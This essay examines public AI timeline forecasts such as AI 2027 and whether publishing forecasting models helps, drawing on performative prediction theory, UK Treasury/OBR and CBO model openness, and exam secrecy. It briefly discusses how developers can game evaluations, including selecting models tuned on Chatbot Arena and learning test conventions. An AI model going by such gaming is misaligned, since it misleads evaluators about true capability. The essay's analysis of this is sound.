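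The simulation, however, started on its publication date, which AI Futures Project gives as 1 April. Counting from then, AI Futures Project calculated a doubling time of about 4 months, slightly shorter than it had forecast. This appears to be a mistake, because the calculation uses 3.2 months for the period from 1 April to 7 August, which is about 4.2 months. Using 4.2 months gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, or 85% of the forecast pace. AI Futures Project published the calculation in a footnote, so any reader can redo it.

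Both figures are slower than the model's median but well within its 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, and a single new AI model is weak evidence. When the authors rebuilt their model in December 2025, they attributed about 0.6 years of the five-year delay to 80% horizons growing more slowly than they had predicted.

A forecaster who says only that AI will be "transformative soon" can't be marked down in this way. But a grader needs to know exactly what the forecast was, so it mattered that the graph on the *AI 2027* website didn't come from the model.

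### Does published code make guesswork look rigorous?

titotal's broadest complaint was that casual readers would see the graphs, appendices and code and assume that the forecast rested on solid evidence. On this view, publishing the model lent it authority that its weakest assumptions hadn't earned.

The authors denied overclaiming. The website's front page said only that trend extrapolations and other research had "informed" the scenario, and it compared the task to predicting how a third world war would go. But they conceded that the timelines forecast had no such explicit warning, and in December 2025 they added one stating that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement. titotal was at least partly right. Most of the inputs that determined the date were guesses, and although Lifland and Jurkovic listed them openly, readers who saw a smooth curve on a graph could miss this.

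AI Futures Project also defended using uncertain models, arguing that people can't avoid making some assumption about when AGI will arrive, and that a model combined with "vibes" is better than vibes alone. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a whole career. A student who refuses to think about AI forecasts is, in effect, assuming that AGI is far away.

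Whether modelling improves a forecast depends on how good the model is and how much weight people give it, and the record so far is mixed. In April 2025 Lifland's preferred method gave a median of December 2028. He distrusted that result and chose 2030 on intuition, and by the end of the year he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Kokotajlo's intuitions pointed to earlier dates than the rebuilt model did, but he mostly went with the model. Three months later he had moved his median to a date more than a year earlier. It is too early to tell which of them modelling helped.

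A better defence of publishing is that it let people find out how much guesswork there was. If Lifland had only announced "2030, in my judgement", titotal would have had no curve to criticise and no code to run backwards. thezvi argued that most claims about the future of AI would fail much faster under this sort of examination, because the reasoning behind them often amounts to "I made it up". thezvi considered the exchange with titotal a successful example of peer review.

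The economist Tyler Cowen, whom thezvi quotes, concluded instead that forecasts of AI disaster need traditional peer review and formal modelling. A journal referee might well have asked why the RE-Bench curve had no effect on the result, and the authors could have fixed the problem before the story spread. It is much less certain that a referee would have run the code backwards.

One weakness of relying on public criticism is that critics mostly choose famous targets. titotal had been content to ignore *AI 2027* and examined its model only after the story kept spreading, including in a video with millions of views. Critics might never have examined an obscure model with the same mistakes. titotal's critique came two months after *AI 2027* was published, and the full reply took about another six. Most people who had seen the story by then probably never heard about either.

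Readers who study the code, or read an analysis by someone who has, can judge the forecast better than they could judge a bare opinion. The complaint about false rigour is fair for readers who see only the graph, since they may trust it more than they would a hunch. But withholding the code wouldn't have helped them, because the graph would still have been on the website and nobody outside the group could have shown that it didn't come from the model.

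## Can publishing a forecast change what it predicts?

A forecast about people can change what they do, and sometimes this makes the forecast self-fulfilling. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default. The bank charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments make a default more likely.

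A self-defeating forecast makes the predicted event less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that leads a government to take drastic action. The disease then spreads less than predicted, and the forecast looks wrong even if it was right about what would have happened without that action.

Both effects make forecasts harder to grade. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that events can confirm a false prediction or refute a correct one. Suppose governments read a forecast of superhuman coders by 2027 and slowed AI development, and no superhuman coder arrived by then. The forecasters could fairly claim that their warning had worked. But forecasters who had been wrong could claim the same, so readers would need separate evidence that the forecast had changed the outcome.

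### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them wrong, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). In response, Grunberg and Modigliani studied a market where suppliers react to a price forecast and so change the price, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Herbert Simon also responded that year, with a paper on election polls that influence voters. Both papers showed that at least one forecast stays correct after publication if the outcome has fixed bounds and changes continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps.

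To see why, suppose a forecaster works out how likely an event would be if she published each possible forecast from 0% to 100%. The true probability couldn't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. So if it never jumps as the forecast rises, it must equal the forecast for at least one forecast, which is called a fixed point. Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the idea to forecasts of several quantities at once.

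For a simple self-fulfilling case, let the probability of an event be 0.2 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the published forecast. A forecaster who ignores her own influence publishes 0.2, and the true probability becomes 0.3. To be right, she needs

$$p = 0.2 + 0.5p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.4$$

In a self-defeating case, the probability might be 0.6 − 0.5*p*. A forecaster who ignores her influence publishes 0.6, which cuts the true probability to 0.3. The forecast that stays correct is again 0.4, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

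She could also get there by trial and error, publishing a forecast, seeing the new probability, and publishing that next:

| Round | Self-fulfilling: forecast | True probability | Self-defeating: forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3875 | 0.375 | 0.4125 |

Each revision halves her forecast's distance from 0.4, because a one-point change in the forecast moves the probability by half a point. If people reacted so strongly that the probability moved by more than a point, each revision would take her forecast further from 0.4.

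A correct forecast can still do harm, because publishing it can change the probability of the event. A published forecast of 0.4 is exactly right if the probability after publication is 0.4. In the self-fulfilling case, if the probability would have been 0.2 without a forecast, publishing doubles it. In the self-defeating case, if it would have been 0.6, publishing cuts it by a third.

### Why the result is hard to use

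A small change in a forecast can sometimes cause a large change in how people react. Suppose a government intervenes only if forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 50% or more, and intervening cuts the chance from 80% to 10%. Publishing any forecast of 50% or more then lowers the chance to 10%, while publishing a lower one leaves it at 80%, so no published forecast can be accurate.

Perdomo's 2025 paper proposes getting around this by choosing the forecast partly at random. In this example, the forecaster could publish 50% three times out of seven and 49% the rest of the time. Over many similar cases, the disaster would happen half the time, which matches her forecasts on average. However, disaster would follow 80% of the 49% forecasts and 10% of the 50% forecasts. Averaging also doesn't help with something that happens once, such as the arrival of AGI.

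Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the forecaster must know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. If people in the self-fulfilling example gave the forecast only half as much weight, the probability would be 0.2 + 0.25*p*. Publishing 0.4 would then produce a true probability of 0.3, and the correct forecast would be about 0.27. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can learn the reaction from experience, with an error roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of outcomes observed. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many outcomes, and AI forecasters have very few to learn from.

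There may also be several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If depositors trust the forecaster completely, a forecast of a run and a forecast of no run can both come true, so she is choosing the outcome as much as predicting it. With enough hermits, the model has a single stable outcome, and a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it.

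*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extends Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a whole economy under uncertainty. It finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Being right and doing well

Perdomo and colleagues called forecasts that influence their own outcomes *performative predictions*, and distinguished two goals a forecaster might have, stability and optimality. A forecast is stable if it is the best one given the reaction it provokes, so the forecaster has no reason to revise it. It is optimal if no other forecast would do better, given the different reaction each would provoke.

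The self-fulfilling example shows the difference. A common way to score a probability forecast is to count the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and square the distance from the forecast. Lower scores are better. With a published forecast *p* and a true probability of 0.2 + 0.5*p*, the average score is

$$(0.2+0.5p)(1-p)^2 + (0.8-0.5p)\,p^2 = 0.2 + 0.1p$$

The stable forecast, 0.4, scores 0.24. The forecaster would get a better score, 0.20, by publishing 0, even though the event would still have a 20% chance of happening. Publishing 0 makes the event rarer, and rare events are easier to predict. In Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example, the optimal forecast exaggerates the bias for a similar reason.

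A forecaster may also care about preventing a disaster, not just about her score. If the event in the self-defeating example is a disaster, she could cut its probability to 0.1 by publishing 100%, whereas publishing the honest 40% would leave it at 0.4. Forecasters who want to prevent disasters therefore have a reason to exaggerate. Exaggerating probably works only for a while, because readers who suspect it will react less strongly to all warnings, including honest ones.

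A stable forecast can be almost worthless. If an event's probability always equals the published forecast, a forecast of 50% is perfectly stable but no more useful than a coin toss, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would be right every time. Perdomo's later paper proves that a forecaster can pass every check of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) found cases where methods for finding stable predictions settle on the worst one available.

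Most of this theory concerns models that people use repeatedly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, use it, and find that the data have changed. A bank can observe how thousands of borrowers react, but someone forecasting AGI has to guess how people will react and will probably never find out how good the guess was.

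### Evidence from central banks

Central banks provide better data on this question than AI forecasters because central banks and private forecasters both publish forecasts regularly. *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?* (Hubert, 2015) found that central banks' inflation forecasts influenced private ones in all five countries studied (Sweden, the UK, Canada, Switzerland and Japan). The influence didn't come from greater accuracy. The other explanations Hubert considered were that central banks have different information and that their forecasts contain hints about future policy.

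His working paper, Hubert (2011), tested for influence using surveys of private forecasters and the central bank's forecast from the previous quarter, which the private forecasters could already have seen. He also allowed for news that arrived between forecasts. That version found influence only in Sweden, the UK and Japan, and linked the influence in Sweden to forecast accuracy. The general conclusion that central banks can influence private forecasts is therefore safer than the result for any one country or any particular explanation.

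Published forecasts can influence private forecasts without improving them. Jain and Sutherland's *How Do Central Bank Projections and Forward Guidance Influence Private-Sector Forecasts?* used data from 23 countries and found that private forecasts became neither more accurate nor closer to one another when central banks published projections of their own interest rates.

These studies measured the effect on other forecasts, not on inflation. They therefore support only the first step of a self-fulfilling forecast, which is a change in what people expect. Central banks also set interest rates, so people have a special reason to pay attention to forecasts that may reveal the banks' plans. An AI company's forecast about its own models may also reveal plans. An outside group has no such plans to reveal, so these studies are a weaker guide to how much its forecasts influence people.

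### Do short timelines encourage a race?

The main worry about publishing forecasts that AGI will arrive soon (short timelines) is that they could make companies and governments hurry. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the prospect of global dominance for whichever country builds AGI first could set off intense competition between the United States and China. Both might then cut back on safety. In this argument, the incentive to race depends on the expected advantage as well as the date, so a government that expects AGI by 2030 has much less reason to race if it doesn't think being first would bring a lasting advantage.

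*AI 2027* combined an early date with a story about a race. A footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* denies that the authors wanted a self-fulfilling prophecy: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" In *Introducing AI 2027*, one author hoped the scenario would make a three-to-five-year timeline feel plausible, or at least get people to explain why they disagreed. There is no reason to doubt these statements, but a reader could still accept the dates, ignore the warning and decide to move faster.

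The usual argument for publishing forecasts is that people need time to prepare. According to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), forecasts of rapid progress may attract money and talent, but shared timelines can also help people coordinate safety research and regulation. The report doesn't measure which effect is larger. Language models drafted most of it, and researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

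Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals, is the best example of a forecast that may have changed what it predicted. The Semiconductor Industry Association used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". This is good evidence that a published trend can shape an industry's decisions, although nobody can know how fast chips would have improved without it. The example gives some support to both sides of the debate over publishing forecasts. The roadmaps helped companies plan together, but Moore's explanation was that each company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up.

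Other people doubt that timelines have so much influence, or worry about a different effect. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a good forecast can help with outreach, but that most updates shouldn't change a strong plan. If so, moving a forecast by a year probably won't start a race either. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* mentions a fear that dramatic timelines could make people fatalistic and less likely to prepare.

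In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra asked readers not to share her draft biological anchors report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its main graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because its conclusions didn't yet represent the "institutional view" of her employer, Open Philanthropy, and because it might contain errors. She didn't mention a race, so her request shouldn't be read as an example of the race argument. She also gave forum readers the full draft and a working model in Python, so she was trying to limit casual publicity while inviting detailed criticism.

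### Have published AI forecasts changed any decisions?

*AI 2027* clearly attracted attention. A few weeks after publication, AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people had visited the website and that team members had given talks at OpenAI, Harvard and the Federation of American Scientists. This does not show that any laboratory, investor or government acted differently as a result.

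Governments have used the language of a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *AI 2027* can't have caused that, because it came out in April 2025. The US government's AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, came out after *AI 2027*, but that alone doesn't show that the forecast influenced the plan. The heads of leading AI companies had also been predicting AGI soon, and officials had their own reasons for wanting to beat China.

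Good evidence would be a record of a decision that cites the forecast, and some reason to think the decision would have been different without it. No such case seems to be public for an AI forecasting model. The race argument is therefore plausible but unproven, as is the hope that short timelines lead to better preparation. In terms of the linear examples, nobody knows the size, or even the sign, of the number multiplying *p*.

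Withholding one forecasting model would probably do little to prevent a race while company leaders keep making similar predictions in public. It would mostly hide the reasoning that lets people challenge an early predicted date. The case for withholding is stronger when governments or investors couldn't get the same information elsewhere and would be likely to respond to it by rushing.

Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by publishing conditional forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend these because a single probability doesn't show decision-makers whether their actions would change it. In the example of the government with a 50% threshold, no single forecast could be right, but the forecaster could publish "80% if the government does nothing and 10% if it intervenes". Both numbers would stay correct whatever the government decided.

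## What do public economic and policy models show about openness?

Governments published economic forecasting models long before anyone published one for AI. The UK Treasury has let outsiders run its model of the economy since 1976. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of laws for the US Congress, has released the code for some of its models, most of it recently. In both countries outsiders have learned a lot from the code, but they usually can't reproduce the official forecast with it.

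### How the Treasury came to open its model

The Treasury built its economic model in 1970 and had placed a copy of the manual in the House of Commons Library by December 1974 (Hansard, 1975). Jeremy Bray, a Labour MP, wanted much more than a manual. In *Mr Lawson tries to put the genie back in the bottle*, Bruce-Gardyne (1985) mocked him for believing that a perfect computer with perfect inputs would print out the one path to happiness.

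Bray got his chance when the Labour government brought an industry bill to Parliament in 1975. Denis Healey, the Chancellor, and senior Treasury officials fiercely opposed his amendment. But Nigel Lawson, then an opposition Conservative MP, saw a way to embarrass the government and persuaded his party's leaders to support Bray. With the help of some Labour backbenchers, the amendment passed.

Schedule 5 of the Industry Act 1975 required the Treasury to keep a model on a computer and let the public use it to make forecasts from their own assumptions, during office hours and for a reasonable fee. The Treasury also had to publish its own forecasts at least twice a year, with margins of error where possible.

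Another clause required the Treasury to analyse, from time to time, the errors that would have remained even if its assumptions had been correct. Suppose the Treasury forecasts growth of 3%, assuming the oil price won't change, but the price doubles and growth is 1%. If rerunning the model with the higher oil price gives 1.5%, then 1.5 points of the two-point miss came from the assumption and half a point from everything else. Outsiders can make this calculation only if they can run the model.

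Bray kept asking when access would start. In April 1976 the Treasury was still negotiating with computer bureaux, companies that rented out time on their machines. It announced licence agreements with several of them on 20 October. By mid-November at least one bureau was offering the model, according to Hansard (1976). Schools, charities and MPs got no special access, but anyone using the model non-commercially paid the Treasury a lower royalty.

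The best-known outside user is the ITEM (Independent Treasury Economic Model) Club, founded in 1977. EY ITEM Club's *Spring Forecast* (2025) calls it the only non-governmental forecasting group to use the Treasury's model. If that is right, the law has produced only one lasting institutional user in nearly 50 years. But the club has regularly published independent forecasts using the government's own equations, which is more or less what Bray had wanted.

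### Ministers who regretted it

Lawson changed his mind once he was in government. In *Forecasts* (1979), a memo he wrote as a Treasury minister, he admitted that it was embarrassing to seek repeal of a duty his own party had put into law. His main objection was to having to keep a computer model at all. He thought it reasonable for Parliament to see forecasts if the government based its policy on them. At the time, the government was making forecasts without basing policy on them, which in theory justified keeping them private. But he expected unpublished forecasts to leak and people to accuse ministers of suppressing them.

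The Treasury later published more than the law required, including estimates of how much room the Chancellor would have for tax cuts. In 1985 Lawson, by then Chancellor, told a committee of MPs that he wanted to stop publishing this figure because foolish talk about it had contributed to the pound's troubles the previous autumn. The MPs replied that they could work it out for themselves. Bruce-Gardyne thought an official Treasury guess was importantly different from a commentator's calculation. He also thought, with some regret, that any loose talk had probably come from the Treasury.

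Peter Sedgwick, who ran the Treasury's forecasting team from 1986 to 1990, defends publication in OMFIF's *Why restricting the role of forecasters is a bad idea* (2025). Denis Healey, the chancellor in 1976, used to claim that with accurate forecasts he would not have needed to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that year. Sedgwick points out that nobody outside government knew the official forecasts in the months before Britain applied for the loan, so publication can't have caused the crisis. The government had to apply because the pound was falling and it was having trouble borrowing.

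### What the code leaves out

The duty to publish forecasts didn't stop ministers from changing them first. After the IMF loan, Healey adjusted the Treasury's forecasts before publication, and Sedgwick thought the changes showed an unwillingness to face bad news about growth and inflation. In 1980 Conservative ministers overruled a very pessimistic Treasury forecast and published one showing a 2.5% fall in GDP. The official figure is now a 2.1% fall, so the ministers' forecast was closer than the Treasury's. Someone with a licence to run the model could not have told from the code whether a minister was hiding bad news or correcting an overly gloomy forecast.

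In June 2010 the Treasury stopped producing its own forecasts, and a new independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), took over. The OBR still uses a version of the 1970 model, which it maintains jointly with the Treasury. According to the OBR, the model takes in a committee's judgements and is not the ultimate source of the forecast.

The model's equation for household spending shows what this means in practice. OBR's *The macroeconomic model* (2013) sets it out in full, with terms for income, wealth, unemployment and other influences. In outline it is

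$$\Delta \log C_t = \text{(effects of income, wealth and so on)} + u_t$$

where *C* is household spending, the left-hand side is roughly its percentage growth in one quarter, and *u* is the residual, the part of that growth the other terms don't explain. Economists estimated the equation on data from 1972 to 2002. It accounted for about 62% of the variation in quarterly growth, so the residuals were often large.

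A forecaster has to decide what the residual will be in future quarters. Setting it to zero is also a judgement, since it assumes that people will go back to behaving as they did before 2003. Suppose the forecaster thinks households have become more cautious and sets *u* at −0.2 percentage points for four quarters. The equation offsets part of this change by pulling spending back towards its usual relation to income. With everything else held fixed, spending still ends the year about 0.6% lower than with a residual of zero, even though the published equation is the same in both cases.

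Much of the forecast also comes from outside the model. The OBR takes oil prices and interest rates from financial markets, and tax receipts from separate models that the tax authority runs. It estimates the economy's capacity with several other methods. For variables like these the code contains only a placeholder:

$$X_t = X_{t-1}$$

The placeholder keeps a variable at its last known value so that the program can run. The OBR's staff replace it with their own figures. Anyone who downloads the code and runs it without changing it will therefore get a forecast that the OBR didn't make and doesn't believe, in which, for example, the oil price never changes. Correa-Jimenez, Davies and Siddique (2024), in *Macroeconomic modelling*, count 627 variables in the model, of which only 34 have equations estimated from people's and companies' past behaviour. The rest are mostly accounting definitions,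 simple rules and outside assumptions.

The ITEM Club's forecasts regularly differed from official ones made with the same 2008 version of the model, which suggests that forecasters' judgement matters. Similarly, in 2025, FutureSearch and *AI 2027* used the same method with different estimates and got dates several years apart.

The code is still useful. The OBR defends using a model on the grounds that it makes judgements consistent with one another. If the committee expects wages to rise faster, the model calculates what that implies for spending, prices and tax. Outsiders with the code can check that calculation and try their own judgements to see how much the results change. They need a separate account of the committee's judgements to know why the official forecast came out as it did.

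The public's legal right to run the model ended when the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 repealed Schedule 5. In practice, access has become easier. The OBR offered the code on request in 2013, and in October 2025 it posted an updated version as a 32-kilobyte file that anyone can download, although running it requires the program EViews. But access now depends on the OBR's goodwill and staffing. In their *Memorandum of Understanding between the Office for Budget Responsibility and HM Treasury* (2025), the two bodies agree to publish updated documentation "as time and resources allow".

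### How much CBO has released

CBO had posted only six models on the code-sharing site GitHub in about five years, according to *A Good Start*, by libertylensecon, a newsletter that has criticised the agency's secrecy. When a congressional committee asked about the slow pace in November 2025, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, cited the work of costing that year's huge tax and spending bill and promised to post more in 2026.

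As promised, CBO released the code for ten models between 17 and 24 February 2026, according to its annual transparency report, *Transparency at CBO* (2026). One projects tariff revenue, another the balances of the Social Security trust funds, and another delays in Navy ship maintenance. By April, CBO had 25 GitHub repositories, compared with the 24 that libertylensecon had counted a little earlier. Several of them only prepare health-insurance data for analysis and aren't forecasting models.

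The newsletter libertylensecon gave CBO credit for this but complained that it had released separate parts of a much larger system. A reader can run the tariff model but can't follow its output through CBO's other calculations to the figure that Congress sees. The newsletter also criticized the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff estimate how tax changes will affect revenue, as "a black box." CBO includes those estimates in its own totals, and they can decide whether a major bill passes. The newsletter wants Congress to pass the CBO Show Your Work Act, which members have introduced regularly since 2017, and extend it to the Joint Committee. This seems the stronger complaint, because even if CBO were completely open, its totals for a tax bill would still depend on estimates from a closed source.

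In a question to CBO, Representative Lloyd Smucker noted that the Yale Budget Lab, a research group, had used the agency's released code for taxes on capital to build its own open-source model. He asked why CBO couldn't make all its work open source.

### Why CBO doesn't publish everything

CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) gives confidential data as one reason the agency doesn't always publish its models' code. Many of the models use tax returns, health records or business information that the law forbids CBO to disclose. Even if CBO published only the code, readers could sometimes infer the confidential data by combining the code with CBO's published projections.

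For example, suppose CBO projects that an industry will pay $210 million in a certain tax, and the code shows that the model multiplies the industry's profits by 21%. Anyone can then work out that the profits are $1 billion. If one company makes up nearly all of the industry, the reader has learned something from its tax return. Real models are more complicated, but the risk of revealing such information is greatest when the code is simple and the published results are detailed, both of which are otherwise good.

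In other cases CBO could safely publish a model, but outsiders still couldn't replicate its results without their own legal access to the data. CBO suggested that Congress could help by giving independent researchers more access to tax data.

The other reason is staff time. CBO has about 270 people and gets more requests from Congress than it can answer. Its analysts revise many models continually, so they have to tidy and explain public versions repeatedly. CBO has no separate transparency team. Almost everyone on the staff spends some time on transparency work, which leaves less time for bills that may be about to go to a vote.

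This is a fair reason to release models gradually, but a weaker reason never to release a model that CBO uses year after year. The agency released ten models in eight days after Congress pressed it, though those were probably among the easier ones to release, and CBO must have prepared them well beforehand.

CBO makes a similar trade-off when it reports uncertainty. It has published ranges, based on its past errors, that it expects to contain the outcome for the deficit and the economy two times out of three. For individual bills, it usually describes uncertainty in words because calculating a range would delay the estimate and data on the likelihood of different outcomes are often missing.

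### When nobody records the outcome

Publishing a forecast and its code doesn't guarantee that anyone can check the forecast later. In 2022, CBO estimated that extra money for tax enforcement would bring in $7.1 billion by the end of 2024. Representative Andrew Clyde told CBO that the true figure was only $1.3 billion, 18% of the forecast, and asked what it had done to prevent such serious errors.

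CBO replied that the $1.3 billion covered only certain projects, such as pursuing wealthy people who hadn't filed tax returns. The IRS hadn't tracked everything it collected with the new money, so nobody knew how far off the forecast was. CBO had already lowered its projections in 2024, partly because the IRS was slow to hire and train auditors. There is reason to think the original estimate was too high, but nobody could work out by how much from its code.

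CBO does better at checking its past projections where good records exist. It regularly evaluates its budget projections, and outsiders can repeat the evaluations using one of its GitHub repositories. For 2024, it found that it had underestimated revenue by 1% and spending by 6%. Its assessments of its economic forecasts go back to 1976 and compare them with forecasts from the White House and private forecasters.

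### Writing a law to fit its score

Congress often limits how much a bill may add to the deficit, and it uses the official estimate, known as the bill's score, to decide whether the bill is within the limit. The people who draft bills know the scoring conventions well, so they can change a bill in ways that improve its score without reducing its long-run cost.

In 2017, for example, Congress allowed a tax bill to add up to $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years, and Senate rules made it hard to add to deficits after that. Lawmakers made the main corporate tax cut permanent but had most of the cuts for individuals expire at the end of 2025, although the ten-year period ran to 2027. The official estimate came out just under the $1.5 trillion limit.

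An expiry date can lower the estimated cost of a tax cut. A cut that costs $150 billion a year costs $1.5 trillion over ten years. If it expires after eight, its estimated cost over the decade is $1.2 trillion, and its sponsors can spend the other $300 billion on something else, even if they fully expect a later Congress to extend the cut. Congress did extend most of the individual tax cuts in 2025, and Senate leaders measured the extension as costing nothing because they used a baseline that assumed the cuts would continue.

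CBO's baseline also has to assume that most large spending programmes will continue after they expire. The January 2025 baseline therefore included $1.1 trillion for food assistance over the following decade, although the programme's legal authority would run out during that period. A bill to extend the programme unchanged would cost nothing against this baseline. CBO usually reports the cost against current law as well, so a careful reader can see both numbers.

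When an administration formally proposes a rule, CBO typically includes 50% of its expected cost in the baseline. If the rule would cost $10 billion, the baseline goes up by $5 billion. A bill to block the rule could then show a saving of $5 billion, even if the rule would never have taken effect. Counting half the cost is sensible when nobody knows what the administration will do, but it also gives lawmakers savings to use that may exist only in the estimate.

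By convention, the score also usually leaves out interest on the extra debt. Suppose a law makes the government borrow $100 billion at the end of each year for ten years, at 4% interest. The score is $1 trillion, but interest adds about $200 billion by the end of the decade. CBO will estimate this cost when Congress asks, and its website has a tool that anyone can use to estimate it.

Drafters can tune a bill to its CBO score without seeing CBO's code. While a bill is still private, CBO gives them confidential preliminary estimates, so they can change a date or a rate and see how the estimate changes. The public normally sees only the final version. AI developers did much the same when they tested many private models on Chatbot Arena and released the one they liked. It is reasonable for CBO to keep early estimates private, since people need room to drop bad ideas and the estimates are often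 partial or soon out of date. But this also prevents the public from seeing whether drafters tuned a bill to its score.

Keeping the conventions secret would make the problem worse, because drafters would still learn them from the preliminary estimates, while readers would no longer know to check the expiry dates. It would be better to publish a second number. In 2025 CBO published projections in which parts of the 2017 tax act continued permanently, which showed readers what projections that assumed expiry had left out.

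British governments also plan around a forecast, using the OBR's to check whether they are on course to meet their own fiscal rules. Sedgwick complains that recent governments have left such a small margin that a slight change in the forecast puts them in breach and brings pressure for new taxes or spending cuts. In 2025 the government considered limiting the OBR to one main forecast a year, hoping to reduce speculation. In a reply published by OMFIF, Sedgwick argued that investors would suspect ministers of concealing bad news, and that the government should leave a bigger margin instead. He might be expected to defend these forecasts, having spent part of his career producing them, but publishing fewer wouldn't increase the margin.

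### What carries over to AI

Publishing a model of the economy, such as the Treasury's, carries little risk of gaming. People may react to a published forecast, but households don't adjust their spending to influence the model's results. The risk arises when someone wants a particular result from the model, such as a legislator writing a tax bill or a bank facing the Federal Reserve's stress tests.

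A model that forecasts AI progress is mostly in the same position as the Treasury's model. A company can't make its AI more capable by studying the equations behind *AI 2027*. It could distort the forecast by raising its scores on the tests that supply the data, but that would require knowing about the tests, not the forecasting model. This could change if a law used a forecast to decide when stricter rules began, because companies would have a reason to study the model as closely as legislative drafters study CBO's conventions.

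A developer facing a capability evaluation is more like the author of a tax bill. The record of public economic models is therefore a good reason to publish AI forecasting models but a poor reason to publish test questions. It does support disclosing an evaluation's conventions to readers, since developers will probably work them out anyway.

The OBR's experience also suggests that forecasters should publish their adjustments as well as their code. When Lifland settled on a later date than his model gave, he adjusted its output by judgment, as the OBR's committee does with residuals. Readers can't reproduce that date by running the program. They also need the size of the adjustment and his reasons for it, and it helps if he records both before anyone knows the outcome.

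Publishing code also doesn't make forecasts easy to compare. Correa-Jimenez and colleagues found that even experts struggle to say why British forecasts differ, because each institution uses its own data, methods and time span. They suggest that every forecaster should also run a "UK standard" forecast, perhaps once a year, with the same data and dates. AI forecasters could do this with little extra work by agreeing on one set of time horizons and one definition of the event. Any remaining differences would then come from their models and judgements.

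Like CBO, AI companies have confidential data, and their best forecasts may depend on unreleased models and plans for computing power. A company could publish its code with invented data instead of the real data. Outsiders couldn't confirm the forecast, but they could find mistakes like the missing subtraction in the *AI 2027* model, which was an error regardless of the inputs. The company would first have to check that nobody could infer the real data from its published forecast.

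Economic forecasters make the same kinds of forecast every year and can grade them against decades of results, which AI forecasters can't do yet. A CBO analyst who changes a model can check whether the new version would have done better in past recessions. Someone forecasting the first superhuman coder has no past cases to test a model on, so outsiders have to rely more on examining the reasoning.

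## Should an examiner publish the model it tests with?

Bank regulators and AI evaluators both have to judge organisations that know more about themselves than their examiners do and would like to know in advance how they will be judged. Economists have worked out some of the conditions under which secrecy makes test-takers behave better, and American bank regulators have tried both secrecy and publication.

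### When secrecy makes people prepare

Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics and an exam tests 10 of them. A student earns $10 for each tested topic she has mastered. If the examiner keeps the 10 topics secret, each topic has a one in ten chance of coming up, so mastering it earns her $1 on average. She learns all 100 topics if she values the time and effort each one takes at $0.50, and none if she values it at $5. If the examiner announces the 10 topics, she learns only those 10 in both cases.

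| Cost of learning a topic | Topics learned if the exam is secret | Topics learned if the examiner announces them |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 100 | 10 |
| $5 | 0 | 10 |

Secrecy therefore helps only when preparation is cheap enough. With *n* topics, *k* of them tested and a reward of *R* for each, the student facing a secret exam learns a topic only if it costs her less than

$$\frac{Rk}{n}$$

If she knows which topics the exam covers, she learns each one that takes less effort than *R*. The economist Edward Lazear made a similar argument in 2006 about school tests and speeding. Drivers who know where the police are will slow down only there. But if the police watch few roads and fines are low, hiding the patrols may leave drivers speeding everywhere.

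The examiner also has options in between. If each topic costs the student $5 to learn, the examiner could announce a list of 19 topics and draw the 10 tested topics from it. Each listed topic then earns the student about $5.26 on average, just enough for her to learn all 19. She would give up if the list had more than 20 topics. To get her to learn the whole syllabus, the examiner would have to test 51 topics or raise the reward above $50, and either would cost about five times as much.

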